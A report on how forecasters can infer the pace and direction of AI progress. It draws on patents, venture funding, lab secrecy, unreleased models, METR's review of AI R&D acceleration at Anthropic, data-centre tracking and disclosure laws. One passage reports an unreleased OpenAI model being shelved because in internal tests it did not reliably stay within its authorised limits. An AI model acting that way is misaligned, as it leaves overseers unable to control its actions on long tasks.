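For nine of the 30 technologies, the estimate was either at least twice the measured rate or less than half of it. An analyst could use the method to sort technologies into fast and slow groups, but not to predict when one of them will reach a particular level.

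These studies are also weaker as forecasts than they first appear. The performance data on aircraft end in 1975, a year before the first patents in the study, and the data on photolithography, a step in making chips, end in 1986. In these cases the patents didn't predict the improvement, because most of them came after it. The method relies on technologies improving at roughly the same rate for decades. Benson and Magee found that their two best measures worked about as well when they used only patents from before 2001, which suggests that the measures change slowly. But a forecaster who wants to know whether progress is about to speed up or slow down needs an indicator that changes before the rate of progress does.

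### Start-ups funded in a boom

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested investment itself, which the patent studies and the study of research communities did not. They examined whether start-ups that raise their first money in a boom turn out differently from the rest. They followed 12,285 American companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had happened to them by the end of 2010.

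Overall, 27 percent of the companies went bankrupt. The figure rises to 55 percent if it includes companies still private more than five years after their last funding round. Companies first funded in busy periods were significantly more likely to go bankrupt. But those that succeeded were worth more when they went public or were acquired, and they obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The difference in the number of patents remained after the researchers accounted for how much money each company had raised.

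Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors were also taking bigger risks, since carelessness alone should have produced more failures without larger successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in a boom investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, plus more radical projects. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same investors' decisions at different times, and it was particularly strong for the most experienced investors.

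A boom might also begin because better or riskier ideas have appeared, with the money only following them. To isolate the effect of the money, the researchers looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, but they get their money from many of the same pension funds and endowments as venture capitalists. When those institutions put more into private investments overall, venture capitalists receive more money even if start-ups haven't become more promising. Start-ups funded with this extra money showed the same pattern. The method assumes that buyout fundraising isn't otherwise related to riskier inventions or a greater appetite for risk two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

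Suppose that of 100 start-ups funded in a quiet year, 25 go bankrupt and ten go public at an average value of $150 million. Of 100 funded in a boom, 35 go bankrupt and eight go public at an average of $300 million. Funding during the boom is then weaker evidence that a particular company will succeed. But the companies that go public are worth $2.4 billion in total, compared with $1.5 billion for those funded in the quiet year, so the additional bankruptcies don't show that the boom was useless.

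The study measured commercial value and patents rather than technical performance, and its period includes the internet bubble. Its main lesson for forecasters is that they shouldn't judge a boom until both its failures and its successes have had time to appear. Argo's closure, for example, was poor evidence about driverless cars in general.

### What venture capital leaves out

In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda (2020) argue that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies. Investors prefer ideas they can test quickly and cheaply, because they can then stop paying for the failures and put more into the successes. Software often fits, but new materials and many kinds of clean energy don't, because a company may need years and an expensive factory to find out whether its product works.

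A lack of venture capital is weak evidence against a technology that is slow or expensive to test. Neural networks were a poor investment for a venture fund in 2004, whatever their scientific promise, because nobody knew how to turn them into a product within a few years. Large language models were easy to sell once they worked but very expensive to train, and OpenAI got its decisive early money from Microsoft. A forecaster who tracked only venture funds would have missed the public research programme that supported neural networks and underestimated Microsoft's role in funding language models.

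Lerner and Nanda also worry that a few firms control a large share of venture capital. If those firms all overlook an idea, it can go unfunded almost everywhere.

### Applying the record to AI

The study of boom-time start-ups applies most directly to neolabs. Forecasters should expect many of them to fail, even if one or two change the field. The study applies much less to Microsoft's or Google's data centres, which will be useful whichever method succeeds.

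The patent results are harder to apply to AI. The technologies they cover had physical measures of performance, such as watts per dollar, that kept the same meaning for decades. AI has no such measure, and developers have to replace its tests as models approach the maximum score. The weak result for patent counts is also no reason to ignore spending on compute. Patent counts don't show what an extra dollar buys, but developers of language models have measured how performance responds to compute.

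Growth is probably a better indicator than size here too. In the study of research communities, size was nearly useless compared with signs of recent growth, and in the production function, progress is fast only while effort keeps growing. So a small research direction that has doubled its researchers and papers in a year may deserve more attention than a large one that has stopped growing, although small numbers make false alarms more likely.

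A forecaster should also compare any signal with the simplest alternative, extending the trend in past results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most past AI forecasts as not very effective, but they give one impressive exception. In the first edition of their textbook (1995), Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. The prediction didn't require knowing how much IBM was spending on its chess computer or whom it had hired.

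Trends of this kind predict well as long as their causes continue. Money and hiring are most useful to a forecaster when they show that those causes may stop, for example because developers can no longer afford the next increase in compute. They are also useful when a method is too new to have a trend, but the most expensive false alarms in this history involved such methods. Without a measured link between spending and results, even a large investment should raise the forecaster's estimate only modestly. For example, if a new method has a 10 percent chance of working within five years, and investors are twice as likely to put a billion dollars into a method that will work as into one that won't, an investment of that size raises the chance to 18 percent.

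## Research that outsiders cannot see

Tests of whether investment and talent predict where AI is heading rely on public data about papers, patents, funding rounds and job changes. Frontier laboratories keep much of their research private, so a forecaster who counts only public research can misjudge the direction and pace of AI progress.

| What companies keep private | Likely error in a forecast |
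|---|---|
| How they divide staff and compute between projects | The forecaster credits a growing budget to the wrong direction |
| Methods they have developed but not published | She believes a problem is unsolved after someone has solved it |
| Models they have trained but not released | She dates a capability too late and may underestimate the pace |
| Projects that failed | She overestimates how often a method works |
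| Companies that have not announced themselves | She misses a new direction and loses track of the researchers who joined it |

In September 2026, Anthropic made a rare disclosure about how it divides its computing. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Outsiders still don't know how Anthropic divided the other 94 percent, so they can't tell from this disclosure which capabilities it was pursuing.

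New companies can also grow large before the public hears of them, so a list of neolabs can miss one of the best funded. In November 2025 the *New York Times* revealed Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos to apply AI to engineering and manufacturing. It already had $6.2 billion in funding and nearly 100 employees, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Companies develop nearly all notable models, so they decide what the public learns about them. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code.

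Such gaps can distort a trend. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they probably understate the growth in model size. The leading developers now often withhold the figure, and estimates of training compute have kept rising.

### Limits on publication

OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

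Google has also become more guarded about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, and one researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind said its updated policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

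An embargo delays evidence. If work on a method doubles every six months and every paper about it appears six months late, a forecaster sees only half the current amount. She can still measure the growth rate correctly while it stays constant, but she will notice any change in it six months late.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff to find out how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

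ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the reasons for the redactions. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons apply most strongly to the methods that work best.

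### Why the missing research is not a random sample

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. An income survey has this problem if the richest people refuse to answer, and more replies from everyone else will not fix it.

Suppose two research directions have 100 projects each. Companies expect the first to be more valuable, so they hide 70 percent of its projects but only 10 percent of the second's. An outsider counts 30 projects in the first and 90 in the second, and concludes that the second direction is three times as large. If companies had hidden 70 percent of both, she would have counted 30 in each. Her totals would still have been far too low, but she would have concluded correctly that the two directions were the same size.

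She could correct the count if she knew the hidden share. In symbols:

$$N = \frac{V}{1-h}$$

Here $N$ is the true number of projects, $V$ is the number she can see and $h$ is the share that companies hide. Thirty visible projects mean 60 in total if companies hide half, and 300 if they hide 90 percent. Outsiders can seldom estimate $h$ much more precisely than "between 50 and 90 percent", so the count alone is nearly useless for comparing a secretive direction with an open one.

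A growing field can even look to outsiders as if it is shrinking. If the first direction doubles to 200 projects, but companies become more protective and hide 90 percent of them, the number of visible projects falls from 30 to 20.

Investment and hiring are useful indicators because they are harder to hide completely than research findings. If a laboratory publishes less about robot hands while advertising for more people to build them, secrecy is a better explanation than loss of interest. The laboratory may have given up on the work if the job postings disappear along with the papers.

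Companies also have reasons to publicise valuable work, since impressive results attract customers, investors and recruits. They often announce the result and withhold the method, as OpenAI did with o1. Failures usually stay private too, so outsiders can overestimate how reliably a method works and underestimate how much effort companies are putting into it.

Secrecy doesn't prove that a project is valuable, because laboratories also rarely publish their many experiments that fail or lead nowhere. A forecaster who assumed that every hidden project was a breakthrough would overestimate progress.

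### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Outsiders can sometimes learn from a lack of publications. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and they reported this in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded.

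Flyorov found no response. Papers on nuclear fission and the names of the leading researchers had practically vanished from the American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to do the same.

Flyorov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission, and the government had since taken over the research. The journals gave him excellent evidence of the direction of that research, but he could learn almost nothing from them about how fast it was moving or how far it had got. The Americans didn't achieve a chain reaction until December 1942.

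His letter may also have had little influence on the Soviet government's decision that autumn to resume its own uranium research. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a uranium bomb, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

An inference like Flyorov's needs two things:

1. **An expected rate of publication.** Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. A review from January 1940 covered nearly 100 papers, although the discovery was only a year old.
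2. **No duller explanation.** Many physicists had left for other war work such as radar, and foreign journals could arrive late. But either of these would have thinned out every branch of physics, and the journals in the library were still full of other subjects.

The first condition can be put into numbers. If papers appear independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none for $t$ years is

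$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A team that normally publishes six papers a year on a topic has about a 5 percent chance of publishing none in a given six-month period. For a team that normally publishes one a year, the chance is 61 percent, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from a six-month gap.

Suppose the busier team would have a 90 percent chance of publishing nothing if its work had become secret, compared with 5 percent if it had not. A lack of papers is then 18 times as likely with secrecy as without it. Now add a 30 percent chance that something ordinary stopped the papers, such as a reorganisation or a change of interests. The chance of seeing no papers without secrecy rises from 5 to 33.5 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2.7.

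Silence from a frontier laboratory is less informative today than in 2017, because these companies now publish little about commercially useful methods. A forecaster would learn more if a university group that normally publishes every month suddenly stopped, or if a company stopped publishing on one topic but continued on similar ones.

### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

OpenAI has repeatedly announced mathematical results from models that it had not released.

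| When OpenAI announced it | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental |
| February 2026 | Attempts at the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof | Internal |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture | Unreleased |
| By 1 August 2026 | Ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade | Internal version of Astra |
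| September 2026 | Claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and of more than 100 others | Unreleased |
| 6 October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | Unreleased |

The February attempts appear in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and the next two entries are from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Outsiders sometimes get access to the model itself soon afterwards. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the ten results.

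The Olympiad result surprised people who had been following the released models. Prediction markets had put the chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 at under 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, although the markets' criteria were slightly stricter than OpenAI's test. Traders could study every public model, but they lacked the most relevant evidence, the performance of a model OpenAI had not released.

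Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* recounts OpenAI's claim that its unreleased model had solved about 100 math problems in less than a month of training. In September 2026 outsiders had hardly any way to check this, because OpenAI hadn't named the problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained about the lack of detail.

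The October release covered 372 families of related results. OpenAI's model had done much of this work earlier, but a forecaster who counted the company's published mathematics would have seen little change until an enormous jump on 6 October. The jump therefore reflected OpenAI's publication schedule as well as its model.

A success rate is also hard to calculate from the manuscripts. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but one family can contain several results or several proofs of the same result, and OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

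Even a rough count of attempts is better than none. When OpenAI announced its ten results in the summer, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried 1,000 problems at $2,000 each to get those ten results, each success cost $200,000.

OpenAI still withheld the prompts and the compute used on each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

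Mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model, though, and they have already found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 percent of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the result is new or important. The release is therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's internal model was well ahead of public ones in mathematics, but weaker evidence of how far ahead it was.

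Releases can also stop for reasons other than slow progress. On 28 September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A forecaster who tracked progress by releases would have missed this model and might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. Counting the model as a finished advance would be equally wrong, since people can't safely leave an agent to do long tasks if it ignores its limits.

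### How agents could separate headcount from effort

A laboratory's research headcount was a reasonable guide to its research effort when people did nearly all the work. Anthropic's own figures suggest this is changing.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it does everything from finding the problem to putting the solution into use, with no human involvement.

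Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic used its own models to rate its work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. The models might overstate Claude's role or miss thinking that people never wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that companies have no standard method for measuring this. Comparisons between companies would therefore be unreliable even if others published similar figures.

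The 26 percent also doesn't measure how many people Claude could replace. Suppose people led all 1,000 of a laboratory's tasks in February. In August they still lead 1,000 tasks, but Claude leads another 350 that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share is now 26 percent, although it hasn't taken over any tasks from people. If the 350 are mostly minor checks, research may hardly have sped up.

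A simple equation shows how effort can grow without any hiring:

$$E = H + qN$$

Research effort, measured in full-time researchers, is $E = H + qN$, where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $N$ is the number of agents running at once, and $q$ is how much useful research an agent does compared with a person. In a laboratory with 2,000 researchers and 30,000 agents, a $q$ of 0.01 means the agents add the equivalent of 300 people, or 15 percent. If $q$ is 0.1, they add the equivalent of 3,000 people, and total effort is two and a half times the human headcount. A new model that doubles $q$ to 0.2 raises total effort by 60 percent, while the laboratory's headcount and job postings stay the same.

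The equation assumes that agents need little supervision. If each researcher can supervise only 15 agents, 2,000 researchers can supervise 30,000, and adding more agents achieves little until the laboratory hires more people. Headcount would then still limit the pace of research, but a forecaster would need to count only the people who can choose good experiments and catch an agent's mistakes.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and the capital share of research spending. Capital here would mostly mean compute, as opposed to salaries. If a laboratory spends $4 billion on research, including $1 billion on staff, the capital share is 75 percent. A rising share could mean that the laboratory is replacing human work with agents, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that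 the laboratory is training larger models.

### Whether research has sped up

METR's investigation is the best available evidence on whether all this AI work has made Anthropic's research faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building its own successors). METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

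The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, although it thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. A forecaster who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the change.

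Public evidence suggests otherwise. Epoch's index has risen at about the same rate since September 2024. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), found no improvement in OpenAI's models on real research tasks. thezvi, who accepts METR's conclusion, concedes that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

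Unreleased models could explain much of the disagreement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Epoch's index also follows the best public model from any company, so it could rise steadily while one company caught up from behind at twice its former speed. METR's finding is about Anthropic, so applying the same figure to the whole industry would be a mistake.

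Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks of staff work and 10 weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their part takes one week and the project takes 11 weeks instead of 22.

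The staff may also be wrong about their own productivity. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. Today's tools are far better, but people may judge their effect just as poorly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

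Outsiders with better access can still disagree with a company's conclusions. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much of the data behind it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

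Outsiders have even less evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic had obvious interests when it published its figures, because it was about to sell shares and was campaigning for the industry to slow down. If it releases the three models METR examined, other people can at least run the same public tests on them and see whether the scores rise as steeply as Anthropic's internal scores did.

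## Public records that can confirm or contradict the signals

Companies that keep their research private still have to file accounts, get permits for their buildings and answer questions in court. They can face penalties for false statements to regulators and judges, so these records are a useful test of what they tell investors and the press.

| What the record shows | How late it arrives | How easily it can mislead | Which claim it tests |
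|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings and accounts: revenue, costs, contracts, staff | About five weeks after a quarter for a listed company; often never for a private one | Not easily for past results; more easily for measures the company defines itself | The company earns, spends or employs as much as it says |
| Planning and air-quality permits: intended buildings and generators | Often a year or more before opening | Fairly easily, because plans change | A company has a real plan for a site |
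| Requests for power connections | Often years before opening | Easily, because developers may apply in several places for one project | A site could get enough electricity |
| Satellite images: cleared land, roofs, cooling equipment | Days to weeks after the work | Fairly easily on power; very easily on who uses the site | A company is building the capacity it announced |
| Chip makers' sales | Weeks after a quarter | Fairly easily, because they rarely name customers | The industry's computing is growing |
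| US visa wage filings: job title, place, salary | Up to several months | Easily, because an application isn't a hire | A company is recruiting for a kind of work |
| Court documents: emails, sworn statements, plans | Months to years | Not easily on dates and facts; more easily on motives | What a company knew or planned at the time |
| Patents: inventions and inventors | Usually 18 months after filing | Easily, because many never become products | A company worked on a method |
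| Papers and code | Weeks to years, or never | Fairly easily, because companies hold back their best methods | A method exists and others can repeat it |
| System cards: the developer's own tests | On or near the release date | Fairly easily, because the developer chooses the tests | A new model can do more than the last |
| Independent evaluations | Days to months after release | Less easily, if the evaluator has good access | The developer's test results hold up |
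| Legally required safety disclosures | From the release date to never | Fairly easily, because companies can redact them | A developer has assessed and managed serious risks |

A patent application filed in January 2026 usually isn't published until July 2027, too late to warn anyone about a model released in 2026. But it can still show that the company was already working on the method when it filed.

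### Company accounts and suppliers' figures

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, according to The National Law Review, and filed publicly on 26 October. The public therefore got the official figures for 2025 ten months after the year ended. Third-quarter results followed on 2 November, only five weeks after the quarter ended.

Early versions of a prospectus can be incomplete. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still described the information as incomplete and subject to change, and stated that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not vouched for its accuracy. The figures are nonetheless more reliable than those in a press release, because auditors examine the annual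 accounts and investors can sue over false statements.

A filing can also test earlier leaks. In August, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported what Anthropic had told investors about its second quarter. The filing later showed revenue of $11.56 billion.

A company's accounts can show how much its staff has grown, which job postings can't. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent from a year earlier. That implies a net gain of about 3,300 employees, from roughly 1,960.

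Suppliers sometimes disclose more than their customers do. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity. eWeek's *Anthropic Taps Google and Broadcom for Largest AI Infrastructure Push Yet* reports that Broadcom disclosed a figure of about 3.5 gigawatts. A forecaster could look for construction on that scale, although Broadcom had an interest in announcing a large deal.

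Chip makers' total sales are a good check on claims about the whole industry. If laboratories announce ever larger data centres while chip sales stay flat, either construction is behind schedule or the chips are coming from somewhere else. But sales are poor evidence about any one laboratory, because a chip maker may sell to a cloud company that rents the chips to several laboratories.

### How Epoch tracks data centres

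Data centres are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a satellite image of cleared land can give a year or more of warning. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (usually within 10 kilometres), run specialised AI chips, and share a hardware owner or an operator.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate what a site can do:

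1. **Find the site.** They start with news, company announcements, databases and social media. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. **Check what it is.** A warehouse can look similar from above, so they look for three things together: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.
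3. **Date the construction.** Free, frequent images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Analysts buy sharper images to count the fans on each cooling unit.
4. **Read the permits.** Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Applications may also include the owner's name and blueprints.
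5. **Estimate the power.** Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can support.
6. **Estimate the chips and their cost.** If the type of chip is unknown, analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
7. **Compare the evidence.** Epoch had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

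The power estimate uses two equations:

$$P_{IT} = \frac{n \times c}{o} \qquad\qquad P_{total} = P_{IT} \times \text{PUE}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ is the heat each can remove, and $o$ allows for heat that doesn't come from the computers. $P_{IT}$ is the power available to the computers, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power divided by the computers' power. Epoch normally assumes a PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

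Suppose an image shows 100 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and $o$ is 1.25. The computers can then use 160 megawatts, and with a PUE of 1.4 the whole site needs 224 megawatts. Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the 160 megawatts by the power of one chip and by about 1.74, which accounts for the rest of the server and the network. If each chip uses 1,000 watts, the site can hold about 92,000 chips.

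The cooling model can be very accurate. Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, based on its seven cooling towers with two fans each. The water flow in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. The model can also fail badly if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

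Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 megawatts, the range is about 360 to 700 megawatts, so a ranking of sites with similar estimates is unreliable. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch ranked Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so estimates for such sites must rely more on other evidence.

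When Epoch and SemiAnalysis disagree, outsiders can examine Epoch's work more easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method, though without much detail on how to read the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

More electricity also accounts for only part of the growth in computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the electric power for the site's computers will rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts. It projects that computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, will rise 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000, because Google will install better chips. A forecaster who tracked only electricity would miss most of the increase in capacity.

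Totals across sites need similar care. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. If Epoch's coverage rose from 30 to 46 percent because analysts found older sites, its total would grow by about half even if nobody had installed a new chip.

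Construction is a better guide to how fast AI is developing than to where it is heading or who is leading. A data center looks the same from above whether it is used to train language models, train robots or serve customers. Epoch marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative, and contracts between laboratories and cloud companies often keep such details secret.

### Visa filings and court documents

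Before a US employer can sponsor a worker for an H-1B visa, it has to tell the Department of Labor the job title, the workplace and the salary. The department publishes this data every quarter. If a laboratory says it is building a chip team in Texas, several applications for chip designers in Austin would support the claim.

The number of applications can differ from the number of hires because one application can cover several workers, an employer may file again when a worker moves to another city, and some applicants never get a visa. Citizens and permanent residents don't appear in the filings. The salary leaves out shares and most bonuses, so someone who checked Meta's reported $200 million offers against these filings could wrongly conclude that the offers were invented.

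Lawsuits can reveal information that regulators don't require. In a trademark case brought by the start-up iyO, an executive working on OpenAI's first consumer device said under oath in June 2025 that it would not be an in-ear device or a wearable. Anyone who read the court papers could rule out earbuds and smart glasses nine months before Epoch found the job postings for the device.

A copyright case against Anthropic showed how the company got some of its training data. In June 2025 the judge wrote that Anthropic had spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. He also wrote that Anthropic had hired the man in charge of this work in February 2024, so the public learned of a significant investment in data about 16 months after it began.

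Forecasters can't plan around documents disclosed in lawsuits, because those disclosures depend on who sues whom. Lawyers also choose the documents that help their side. An email is good evidence of what its writer proposed the day it was sent, but the company may have dropped the proposal a week later.

### Patents, papers, code and tests

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. In the United States, an applicant who doesn't seek patents abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. A company may also choose not to apply, because a patent discloses the invention to competitors. So a patent is decent evidence that a company worked on something, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it didn't.

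Papers appear sooner when companies allow them, and code can appear even earlier. Programmers sometimes add support for a new chip or model to public software before its launch, because customers will need the software on the first day. Working code is harder to exaggerate than a description, since other people can run it. But a code library's support for a chip doesn't show that many customers will use the chip.

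A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests, risks and limits. It is normally published when the model is released, so it is one of the fastest ways to check whether capability has risen. But the developer chooses which tests to report and how much computing power to use on them, so two companies' scores may not be comparable.

Independent evaluators can give every model the same tests under the same conditions. They usually start later, and most can test only models that a company has released or agreed to show them. If a system card reports a large gain and an independent evaluator finds none, different test conditions may be the reason, but the forecaster should lower her estimate until someone explains the discrepancy.

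### What the disclosure laws make public

Europe and several American states now require frontier developers to disclose safety information. Most of these laws separate what a company must publish from what it must tell officials.

| Law | What becomes public | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data; a list of models that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documents on request; notice of very large models; serious incidents |
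| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; individual incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Individual incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A safety framework and probably an abridged account of an outside audit | Incident reports and probably fuller audit findings |

The EU's technical documents would be the most valuable to forecasters, since they include the number of parameters and the training compute, which leading developers often don't publish. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for them but has to keep trade secrets confidential. The public summary of training data is much vaguer. One of its size bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), a 10,000-fold range.

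Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than $10^{25}$ operations in training, so officials can learn about a large model while the company is still training it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but forecasters who rely on it may not learn about a model until after its release.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details.

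Developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could contain early evidence about unreleased models, but outsiders can't obtain them under the state's public records law. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies.

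New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will also publish yearly reports. Illinois adds an audit by an outside firm, which could show whether a company follows its own framework, since the framework only describes what the company intends to do.

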